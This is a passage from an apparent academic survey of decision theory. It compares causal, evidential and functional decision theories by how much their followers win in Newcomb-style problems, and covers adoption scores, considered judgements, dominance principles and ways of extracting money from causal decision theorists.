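One-boxers answer that the opportunities differ only because of how the players choose. Nobody gets blue eyes by taking one box, but almost everyone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem finds a million. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) presents this exchange as a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica says she makes her own opportunities by deciding to one-box.

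Chloe asks Erica to imagine playing repeatedly. If a choice in one round doesn't affect the forecasts for later rounds, the predictor could make every forecast before the first round, and so settle which series of boxes each player will face before anyone chooses. Erica concedes that she doesn't literally make her opportunities. She still thinks she should want evidence that she faces the best series, which is what an evidential decision theorist would say.

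In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) tries to show that two-boxers had the chance to win a million all along. The argument starts from a kind of story that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced into the free will debate. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones can't decide to vote for McCain unless a certain brain pattern appears a few seconds earlier. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones choose Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama on his own. Frankfurt's followers typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

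Ahmed first changes the story so that Black no longer interferes with Jones's choice but will reprogram the voting machine if the pattern appears, so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can now press the McCain button, but he still can't cast a vote for McCain. Then Ahmed replaces the votes with money. The "O" button pays $1,000 and the "M" button pays nothing. If the pattern appears, Black adds $1,000,000 to what each button pays. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing "M" is one-boxing. The pattern doesn't appear, and Jones presses "O" and gets $1,000. But he had an opportunity to press "M", and no opportunity to press "M" without getting the million, so he had an opportunity to get the million.

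The conclusion follows from the premises, but a causalist can reject one of them. Because the pattern never appeared, the machine was in its ordinary state, and pressing "M" would have paid nothing. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this about the money must also say that Jones could have voted for McCain in the original story. That is a problem only for causalists who accept the usual reading of Frankfurt's cases.

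The philosopher Adam Bales has suggested that a comparison is fair only if the agents' circumstances match in everything except their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Both sides could accept this condition. Suppose that black-haired people get $1,000,000 for pressing a button marked "black", blonde people get $100 for pressing one marked "blonde", and anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. People who press "black" end up richer, but blondes would be foolish to copy them. The condition rules out this comparison because pressing a button makes no difference to anyone's hair color.

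The condition gives different results in Newcomb's problem depending on what "makes a difference" means. If it means "causes", box B must hold the same amount for one-boxers and two-boxers, and two-boxers get $1,000 more. If it means "is evidence for", the amounts may differ, and one-boxers get $979,000 more. Bales concludes that the taunt works only against someone who has already given up CDT. That seems right, and the same limit applies to a causalist who argues simply that one-boxing makes no difference to what is in the box.

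### Arntzenius's baseball bets

Frank Arntzenius answered the taunt with a case in which EDT agents seem to end up poorer. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, an agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor of both the games and her choices tells her whether she will win her bet.

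If the predictor says she will win, betting on the Red Sox is worth $2 to an EDT agent and betting on the Yankees is worth $1. If the predictor says she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet costs her $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox. According to Arntzenius, a CDT agent always bets on the Yankees, because the announcement on its own has no bearing on who wins the game. Their average results per game are

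EDT: 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70

CDT: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70

Both agents face the same games and bets, the Yankees' record is the same for both, and nobody rewards either agent in advance. But the agents hear different things, since an EDT agent hears before 90% of games that she will lose, and a CDT agent hears this before only 10%.

Ahmed and Price use Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe in backwards causation to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of acts. Wells, who credits them and others, gives a version of this second objection. Among agents who hear that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox get $2 and those who bet on the Yankees get $1. Among agents who hear that they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2. So Red Sox bettors are $1 ahead in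 both groups. Before the announcement, EDT recommends betting on the Yankees. EDT seems to lose money only if one combines its recommendation after the announcement with the average winnings calculated before it.

Two-boxers defend themselves in much the same way when they point out that they are $1,000 ahead among players with a full box and among players with an empty one. But the agent in the baseball case has heard the announcement, whereas a player in Newcomb's problem hasn't seen inside box B. Ahmed relies on this difference in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, where he says that what counts is what an agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. Schwarz, in a discussion of the book, objects that Ahmed also calculates the expected payoff from probabilities conditional on the act. Judging a theory by that standard means checking whether it agrees with EDT.

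The baseball case also relies on Arntzenius's assumption that the CDT agent has no beliefs about which bet she will choose. If she can anticipate her choice, and the predictor says she will lose, her preference becomes unstable. Under CDT, she should bet on the Yankees only if she gives them more than a two-thirds chance of winning. If she expects to bet on them and lose, she must expect them to lose, so betting on the Red Sox looks better. Once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees look better again, as in Death in Damascus. Wells shows that letting agents pay to silence the predictor doesn't fix the example, because a CDT agent who can anticipate her choice would pay as well.

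### Wells's coin toss

Wells then offers a problem in which CDT gives steady advice and everyone has the same opportunities. A distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill in a box. The agent must take the box, but can choose to pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. Paying is obviously foolish. It loses $2,000 on average, while taking the box for free gains $1,000.

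After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it, and then sets a light:

| Contents of the box | Forecast: the agent will buy | Forecast: the agent will take it free |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 cheque | On or off, by coin toss | On |
| $4,000 bill | Off | On or off, by coin toss |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. She can't commit to a choice in advance.

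If the light is on and the predictor is 99% accurate, an EDT agent reasons that buying the box almost guarantees a cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off for a buyer with a bill. Taking the box for free leaves about a one-in-three chance of a bill. If the light is off, taking the box for free almost guarantees a bill, and buying it leaves about a one-in-three chance of a cheque. Wells calculates these values:

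| Light | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| Off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |

So an EDT agent who looks at the light will buy the box, whatever she sees. She can foresee this, and before looking she would much rather take the box for free. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box without looking at the light, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent can't change what is in the box, so he takes it for free whether the light is on or off. He has no reason to pay the fee, and gains $1,000 on average.

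A fair coin determines what is in the box before the predictor does anything, so half of the agents following each theory get a cheque and half get a bill. Wells concludes that the only good explanation for the $2,000 difference is that EDT gives bad advice. An evidentialist might blame her inability to commit in advance, because if she could commit to taking the box for free, she would do as well as the CDT agent. But the CDT agent can't commit in advance either, so this inability doesn't explain why he does better.

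Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents with the same opportunities. He argues that the example could yield four different problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents and end up poorer. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the agents start with different evidence, because each knows, when deciding whether to pay the fee, which theory they will follow later.

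The two agents do face different prospects, and the difference matters. An EDT agent that declines the fee will buy the box later and lose $2,000 on average, while a CDT agent that declines will gain $1,000 on average. But Weatherson points out that the agents in Newcomb's problem differ in the same way, since a self-aware EDT agent believes that box B is full and a self-aware CDT agent believes that it is empty. If different beliefs about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't compare the theories by their winnings in Newcomb's problem either.

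The second choice in Wells's problem has the same structure as the baseball bets. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and everyone looks at the light. The light is on for 75% of people who take the box for free and only 25% of those who buy it. Buyers do better than takers among people who see the light in the same state, but takers do better overall.

| Problem | All players | Only players in the same situation |
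|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 | Same contents of box B: two-boxers ahead by $1,000 |
| Baseball bets | Yankees bettors ahead by $1.40 | Same announcement: Red Sox bettors ahead by $1 |
| Wells's problem, after looking | Takers ahead by $3,000 | Same light: buyers ahead by $333 |

Evidentialists rely on the middle column for Newcomb's problem and the right-hand column for the other two. Causalists do the reverse. Each side applies a principle in choosing its columns. As Schwarz explains, Ahmed holds fixed what the agent knows when she chooses, which includes the announcement and the light but not the contents of box B. Schwarz holds fixed the relevant facts outside the agent's control, which include the contents of the box whether or not she can see them.

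Defenders of FDT compare winnings in yet another way. When both boxes are transparent, they group together everyone who plays, whatever each player sees, and FDT agents then end up richest. An evidentialist who objects that the FDT agents faced a better choice is making the same reply that causalists make to the original taunt. Schwarz admits he has no argument for the causalist's comparison that an opponent would have to accept, and he thinks evidentialists and defenders of FDT have none for theirs.

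The way of counting also matters in the case of John, who pays to make a red light less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein use this case against the taunt, because payers are tortured as often as everyone else and end up with less money. But payers also see more red lights, so a smaller share of those lights come before torture. An evidentialist can therefore say that payers do better if each red light is counted separately. It is hard to see why that share should matter when the same number of people are tortured.

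### Newcomb University

Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020) turns the taunt into a short play. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, walks a visitor called Neutra down a corridor and keeps sticking a finger into what look like electrical outlets, getting a painful shock each time. Neutra and the other passers-by leave the outlets alone and get no shocks.

Causey explains that each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether that person will touch it. It then runs one of two programs:

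| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch it | Shock | Pleasant melody |
| Leave it alone | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching the outlet is better whichever program is running, so CDT recommends it. The predictions are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody or felt the worse shock. Causey expects a shock from each outlet but touches it anyway, because not touching it would bring a slightly worse one.

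Causey does worst when Neutra compares everyone who walks down the corridor. Causey compares only people whose outlet is running the same program, and among them, those who leave the outlet alone do worse. Elga notes, as a possible defence, that nearly every outcome available to Causey involves a shock, so choosing the milder one isn't embarrassing. Causey could also admit that it would be better to become a person who doesn't touch these outlets, without admitting that touching them is irrational.

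A week later, Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, an evidential decision theorist, who prepares to shock her with a stun gun for her own good. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today. If it predicted that she would, it did nothing. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra 20 shocks, each as painful as one from the stun gun. Shocking Neutra now is therefore good evidence that she will have had only one shock in total. Neutra remembers whether she got the 20 shocks and offers to tell Evidentia. Evidentia covers her ears, because either answer would convince her that shocking Neutra was pointless. If she were going to listen, the device would have predicted that she wouldn't shock Neutra, and would have given Neutra the 20 shocks.

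The two scenes have the same structure, apart from what Elga calls "window dressing". Touching the outlet and sparing the visitor correspond to two-boxing, and leaving the outlet alone and shocking the visitor correspond to one-boxing. In both scenes, the total number of shocks favours EDT. Causey gets shocks that other people avoid, while Evidentia's visitors get one shock where a causal decision theorist's visitors would get 20. Yet many readers will think Causey is foolish in the first scene and Evidentia is foolish in the second, which would mean their intuitions don't follow the total.

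Elga suspects that readers don't fully believe the descriptions, and half suppose that the outlets are ordinary outlets and the device is an ordinary smoke detector. If the professors took those possibilities seriously enough, CDT and EDT would both tell them to stop, so Elga doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. Elga thinks that a defender of either theory also has to explain why the opposite answer is so tempting. That is a fair demand, and the taunt alone doesn't provide that explanation.

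### Which long run is fair

Gallow's dialogue goes further than the other exchanges because Chloe has to say exactly which comparison she thinks is fair. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $10,000 and the predictor is 90% accurate. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $110,000.

Under Erica's rule, two people face the same choice if they have the same options, evidence, values and probabilities, including the probability of each state given each act. A player who sees money in a transparent cup therefore doesn't face the same choice as a player who sees an empty one. Erica imagines each person facing their choice repeatedly and always picking the same option, and she calls that option irrational if always picking another would do better in the long run. This makes one-boxing rational, because her expected returns are the values that EDT assigns.

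Chloe first proposes comparing both acts in the same long run. In the series of boxes that a two-boxer should expect, two-boxing averages $110,000 and one-boxing would average $100,000, so two-boxing passes her test. Erica responds with a game in which a predictor, who is right 80% of the time, puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but the white door would average $80 in that same long run, so the black door fails the test. The white door fails for the same reason, which means neither choice passes.

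Chloe's next idea is to judge strategies that mix the two acts, like a CDT agent in Death in Damascus who ends up undecided. If she opens each door half the time, the money is behind each door half the time, and no other strategy seems to do better. She calculates that she will average $50. Erica points out that this assumes Chloe's choices are unpredictable. The predictor is still right 80% of the time, so Chloe will average $20.

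Chloe then decides to compare strategies as if nobody could predict them. Erica tests this with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expects the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is 90% accurate. The two envelopes look equally good to Chloe when she is 87.5% likely to take X. That strategy would average $20 if the predictor made the same forecasts equally often but they were unrelated to her actual choices. In the actual game, it averages about $11.25, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20, so Chloe can't say that she did as well as possible in her own long run.

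In the end, Chloe gives up comparing total winnings. She decides that a rational choice is one that adds the most money, compared with what the other act would have earned in the same long run:

| Game and choice | Average winnings | What the other act would average in the same long run | Money added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one box | $900,000 | $910,000 | −$10,000 |
| Newcomb: two boxes | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
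| Doors: either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelopes: X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelopes: Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Two-boxing now wins in Newcomb's problem, both doors are permissible, and the player should take envelope X. Chloe accepts that X leaves her poorer than Erica. She says that players should get credit only for the money their choices create, not for money the predictor gives them, and asks Erica, "why'd you lose so much money?"

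Erica and Chloe agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether to judge a choice by the second column or the last one, both of which are in dollars. Chloe's rule is consistent and avoids the trouble with the doors, but it requires a player to turn down a sure $20 for a gamble that averages $10. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason, independent of Newcomb's problem, to doubt her version of CDT.

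Chloe's rule can also win on total money. In a game that Weatherson describes, a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted the player's strategy but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player gets these payoffs, in units of utility:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
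| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone announces "Up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent announces "Down", because a correctly predicted "Down" yields 44 and a correctly predicted "Up" yields an average of 34. The demon can then infer from her announcements how the coin landed, and she averages 42. A follower of Gallow's theory, which agrees with Chloe's rule here, announces "Up" on tails as well. The demon then learns nothing about the coin and has to guess at random, so the player averages 127.

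The two players face the same coin, the same payoffs and an equally accurate demon, but the demon has predicted a different strategy for each. Weatherson adds that the players have the same beliefs about themselves when the coin lands tails, so Ahmed's complaint about Wells's problem doesn't apply. The example doesn't show that every version of CDT beats EDT, because on some versions of CDT the player would announce "Down" too.

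Weatherson doesn't use the game to argue for Gallow's theory either. Nearly all of the theory's lead comes from the payoff of 400 for announcing "Up" on heads when the demon guesses wrongly. If that payoff were between 0 and 60, EDT agents would have the higher average. But both theories recommend "Up" on heads at any positive payoff, and they disagree only about what to do on tails, where the 400 is no longer available. Which agents win more therefore depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the choice the theories disagree about.

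## Scoring by adoption, by verdict or by exploitability

The dispute over winnings is largely about which players to compare. One way to avoid it is to compare whole populations. A government that could choose everyone's decision theory, perhaps by teaching it in schools, would want to know the average winnings if everyone followed CDT and if everyone followed EDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, turns this question into a formal score.

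### Adoption by a whole population

A theory d has the score

E(U(d))

where U(d) is the utility a person would get if an intervention made the whole population follow d, and E is the average over that population. Sjölander describes the population with a set of equations for what causes what. One equation determines which decision theory each person follows. The intervention replaces that equation with d and leaves the others as they are.

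In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize of $1,000 and z the large prize of $1,000,000. Let f(d) be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for a person in a population that follows d. If everyone follows CDT, everyone takes both boxes, and if everyone follows EDT, everyone takes one. The scores are therefore

CDT: x + z × (1 − f(CDT))

EDT: z × (1 − f(EDT))

Subtracting the second from the first leaves x − z × Δ, where Δ = f(CDT) − f(EDT) is the theory's effect on the forecast. CDT has the higher score when

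Δ < x/z = 0.001

CDT wins if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the share of two-boxing forecasts by less than 0.1 percentage points.

If the predictor detects which theory people hold and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98. CDT then scores $11,000 and EDT $990,000, the same as their usual winnings. But a predictor might reach 99% accuracy by checking people's age and family background, if those largely determine which theory they hold. A reform changes people's theory but not their age or background, so the forecasts stay the same and Δ is 0. If 70% of the forecasts are for two-boxing, CDT scores $301,000 and EDT $300,000.

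The score depends on what causes the forecast, but an EDT agent chooses by correlation. It one-boxes if two-boxing forecasts are over 0.1 percentage points more common among two-boxers than among one-boxers, whether or not that correlation would survive a reform. Sjölander also assumes that EDT agents know the true averages for one-boxers and two-boxers. But once everyone follows EDT, nobody two-boxes, so there is no two-boxer average to know. The smoking lesion has the same flaw, since no EDT agent smokes. Sjölander grants that the assumption has a "touch of circularity", but answers that the agents' beliefs come first and help to produce the reality they describe. That may work for the belief about one-boxers, but the reformed population has no two-boxers who could make the belief about them true.

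Sjölander doesn't score FDT, but the results extend to it. If the forecasts depend only on which act a theory recommends, every theory that makes everyone one-box gets EDT's score, and every theory that makes everyone two-box gets CDT's. An FDT agent one-boxes when its output raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, which is also the threshold for Δ. FDT therefore gets the higher of the two scores if its agents correctly judge how much their output changes that probability, and if adopting the theory changes it by the same amount.

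A theory that randomises can sometimes do even better. Suppose the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p² for someone who two-boxes with probability p. By Sjölander's formula, the best value of p is 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always one-boxing.

### Personal decision theory

Sjölander also proves some general results, assuming that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. The second assumption rules out, for example, CDT making its followers unhappy by making them too introspective.

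If agents' beliefs are correct, all EDT agents choose the same act, and so do all CDT agents, because Sjölander defines both theories in terms of population averages. If, in addition, agents' theory affects their money only through their act, CDT scores at least as well as any theory that has everyone do the same thing, including EDT. This result doesn't cover Newcomb's problem when people's theory influences the forecast, because their theory then also affects their money through the forecast.

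A new theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory (PDT), scores highest under both assumptions. A PDT agent chooses by her own expected utility under each act instead of the population's average. Suppose 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% better off not smoking, and each person scores 1 for choosing the better option and 0 for the worse. CDT agents who know these figures all smoke, so they average 0.7. PDT agents each know which group they are in, so they all choose correctly and average 1.

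This comparison gives PDT agents knowledge that CDT agents lack. In Sjölander's model, each act has only one possible outcome for a given person, so a PDT agent with correct beliefs knows exactly what she would get from every act, including the ones she doesn't choose. In Newcomb's problem, she would in effect know what is in box B. If people acted on hunches about themselves that were right only 60% of the time, they would average 0.6 in the smoking example and do worse than CDT agents. A CDT agent who knew which group she was in would normally use that knowledge too. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand CDT this way, in which case the theorem shows the value of self-knowledge more than that of a new decision rule.

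### Testing theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also rates theories by what happens to people who adopt them. Greene compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who varies one thing, controls for the rest, and measures the effect. A decision theorist can do this by thought alone, because the description of a problem determines the results.

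The experimenter must first choose what to vary, and Greene thinks this choice explains most of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem:

| What the experimenter varies | What she holds constant | Best with an opaque box B | Best with a transparent box B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| The act | Everything the act is no evidence about | One box | Two boxes |
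| The theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box |

The rows match the verdicts of CDT, EDT and FDT. Greene favours varying the theory, because it is odd to think of rationality as a handicap. If people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who do best are presumably the most rational. In the smoking lesion, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so Greene can reject EDT's advice without appealing to intuition.

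One obstacle is that rational choice depends on what an agent believes, but an experiment measures what actually happens. Greene solves this by imagining a world in which the real chances match the agent's probabilities. Decision theorists already do this without saying so. For example, in the original version of Newcomb's problem, Nozick stipulated only that the player has great confidence in the predictor, which doesn't imply that one-boxers really end up richer.

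The result also depends on when the experiment starts. Greene starts it when the agent could first adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't have caused it, and Greene thinks a test that counts the forecast would rate whatever produced the agent. Adopting a two-boxing theory would then gain the agent $1,000. An FDT agent would still one-box if the predictor had modelled its procedure, so FDT isn't always the best theory to adopt.

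The result can also depend on how many people adopt the theory. Suppose twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma both follow CDT, so they defect and get $1,000 each. If a reformer converts both to EDT, they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. If she converts only one and he knows it, he has no reason to expect his twin to cooperate, so he defects and still gets $1,000. Sjölander's model assumes that people act independently and would need extending to cover this case.

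### The theory to adopt and the act to choose

Schwarz treats the question of which theory to adopt as one for an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get the most utility over its lifetime. He accepts that selfish agents in a world like ours might do better with FDT, but denies that this makes FDT's advice rational. In his view, a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1 should pay, even if an engineer would have built the victim to refuse, because refusing was meant to prevent blackmail that has already happened.

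An engineer can also change what agents care about. Suppose a CDT agent in the twin problem cares about her twin's money as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, cooperating gives them $2,000,000 between them and defecting gives them $1,001,000. If the twin defects, cooperating gives them $1,001,000 and defecting gives them $2,000. Cooperating is better either way, so she cooperates. Similarly, a CDT agent who is proud enough will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would therefore build a CDT agent that cares about other people. This agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

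Greene's comparison excludes this solution by giving all the agents the same goals. That is reasonable for a test of decision theories, but it means the winner may not be what an engineer should build.

Schwarz also describes a case where FDT agents seem to have worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. Converting him alone to CDT would give him a better life, since the change can't affect his father's decision. If every generation were converted, he might never have been born, and an adoption score would then need a rule for counting people who don't exist.

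Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gets better results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents, because an agent already facing a blackmailer is better off paying. Schwarz admits having no proof that this is the right test. Greene's argument doesn't settle which test is right either, because someone who thinks a rational act can leave a person worse off than an irrational disposition can accept that rationality is sometimes a handicap.

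### Considered judgement

Scoring by verdict means checking whether what each theory recommends in a problem is what people think rational after reflection. It relies on judgements about single acts, such as Schwarz's judgement that the blackmail victim should pay. This method can detect bad advice that hardly affects an average. FDT's advice in Bomb costs its followers far less than a cent on average, but some readers will think it terrible.

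The method needs people to agree on the right answer, but they don't agree on Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39% favored two-boxing and 31% favored one-boxing. In the 2009 survey, whose figures Mizrahi reproduces, the shares were 31.4% and 21.3%. Only the 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question, so comparing only the philosophers who took a side is safer. Two-boxers made up about 60% of them in 2009 and 56% in 2020. A majority that small can't establish that one-boxing is a mistake.

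Other groups tend to prefer one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* lists three early results. In 1974, 652 *Scientific American* readers wrote in, and 483 of them chose one box. So did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment and 26 of 40 in a 1992 experiment. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises a review by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. They found that philosophers, especially specialists in decision theory, favoured two boxes, while most other groups were closer to an even split and leaned towards one box.

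It isn't obvious whose judgement should count. Specialists have thought about the problem for longer, but they may also have learned to see it through the theory they were taught. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that many one-boxers may unconsciously treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection. If so, they are answering a different problem, and their answers are no evidence against CDT. But the paper's experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

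Specialists' judgements can also follow their theories closely. Schwarz knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad verdict, and suspects that Ahmed would say the same about EDT. If so, each would give his own theory a perfect score.

### Dominance as a test

A general principle might be a better standard than judgements about particular cases. For example, causal decision theorists often appeal to dominance, because two-boxing leaves the agent $1,000 richer than one-boxing whether box B is full or empty.

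Yudkowsky and Soares reply that each theory has its own notion of dominance. A CDT agent compares the two acts while holding the forecast constant, so two-boxing dominates. An FDT agent holds constant the way the forecast depends on its procedure, so switching from one box to two also changes the forecast and makes the agent poorer. By that standard, CDT agents choose the dominated act. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance can't be a neutral test and that comparing how much utility agents get is better.

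They also construct a version for EDT, in which one act dominates another if it has the higher expected utility given that the agent does it. By this definition, refraining dominates smoking in the smoking lesion problem. This is unfair to evidentialists, because the definition restates EDT's formula. As Greene notes, evidentialists use ordinary dominance reasoning only when the acts give no evidence about the states, so they needn't say that either act dominates the other in this problem.

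Causalists can answer that they imagine alternatives in the ordinary way. Suppose box B is empty and someone asks what would happen if the agent took only that box. Schwarz says the natural answer in English is that she would get an empty box. Under FDT, the relevant answer is that she would probably find a million.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT agents imagine something impossible when they imagine a different act coming from a procedure whose output hasn't changed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays the wrong sum. Schwarz replies that a causalist can imagine the procedure's output changing along with the act. Then only the forecast is wrong, which is possible because a 99% accurate predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

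This is a good answer to the charge of impossibility. The appeal to ordinary English is weaker, because it shows only that CDT agents ask a familiar question, not that a rational choice depends on the answer.

Schwarz says the case for standard decision theories also rests on representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler requirements on preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can use Joyce's theorem for CDT to support FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities, which FDT's impossible suppositions may not allow.

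Greene takes another principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve: if an agent lacks some information but knows she would choose the same option whatever it turned out to be, she should choose that option now. EDT violates this principle because an EDT agent would take both boxes whether she saw that box B was full or empty, yet takes only one when the box is opaque. CDT satisfies it by recommending both boxes every time. The principle doesn't apply to an FDT agent, who would take one box on seeing that box B was full and two on seeing that it was empty. An evidentialist can reject the principle by arguing that a choice stops being evidence about the box once the agent has looked inside.

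### Extracting money from CDT agents

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, look for a failure that is harder to excuse. A CDT agent who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 can say that the million was never available. It would have no such excuse for buying something that loses money when it could have declined at no cost.

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

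A box that the buyer chooses therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so buying it is worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent buys nothing, and Oesterheld and Conitzer say that other one-boxing theories, including FDT, give the same advice. A CDT agent treats the contents as already settled. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or neither, and box 2 contains money if she predicted box 1 or neither:

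P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 50% or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he takes his own choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller's predictions don't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, a CDT agent still values one of them at $1.05 or more. She pays out 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average, so she makes about 5 cents per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this profit gives people a reason to set up such offers, so a causalist can't dismiss them as easily as Newcomb's problem.

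A second offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. A CDT agent knows that he would otherwise buy one on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. An agent who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the fault lies with Tuesday's choice.

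*Dutch-Booking CDT* gives a more general method. It works when what a CDT agent expects from an act differs from what it will expect once it has acted. A bookmaker offers one bet along with the act and another right after it. In the Adversarial Offer, for example, she could charge the buyer $0.49 for a ticket that pays $1 if the box he chooses contains money, then buy the ticket back for $0.26 once he has chosen. He would lose $0.23 for certain. But a buyer who foresees the second bet might refuse the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer put their cancellation offer before the sale to avoid a similar problem.

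### Causalist replies

The simplest reply is to be unpredictable. A buyer who picks a box with a truly random coin finds money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. But CDT doesn't require him to toss a coin, because when both boxes look equally good, he has no reason to prefer tossing a coin to just picking one. The seller could also empty both boxes whenever she sees a buyer toss a coin. And a deterministic computer program can't be unpredictable to a seller who has read its code. People are somewhat predictable too. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

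Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On the version of CDT he prefers, a choice must have the highest expected utility at the time the agent makes it. A buyer who settles on box 1 will expect box 2 to contain $3, so he can't rationally settle on box 1, and the same is true of box 2. He can't settle on buying neither, because both would then probably contain $3. He should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit and does better than an EDT agent.

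If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing then seems better than buying a box, but also considers the view that there is no rational advice to give. On that view, CDT doesn't recommend a loss, but a predictable agent gets no guidance in a problem that EDT and FDT agents handle easily. Anyone comparing the theories would have to decide whether giving no advice is better than giving bad advice.

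Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a change to CDT that keeps two-boxing. The buyer could consider several probability assignments, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by its lowest expected payoff across them. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is still $1,000 better under every assignment. The offer is therefore a stronger objection to standard CDT than to two-boxing.

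Schwarz finds a game by Gallow more troubling. The player takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has already predicted which box the player will end up with and put $0 in it, $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the third. Suppose the player takes A. If she expects to keep it, she believes that A contains $0 and B contains $100. If she expects to swap, she believes that A contains the debt and B contains $0. Either way, she believes that B is worth $100 more than A, so a CDT agent pays the $60, gets an empty box and loses $60. An EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

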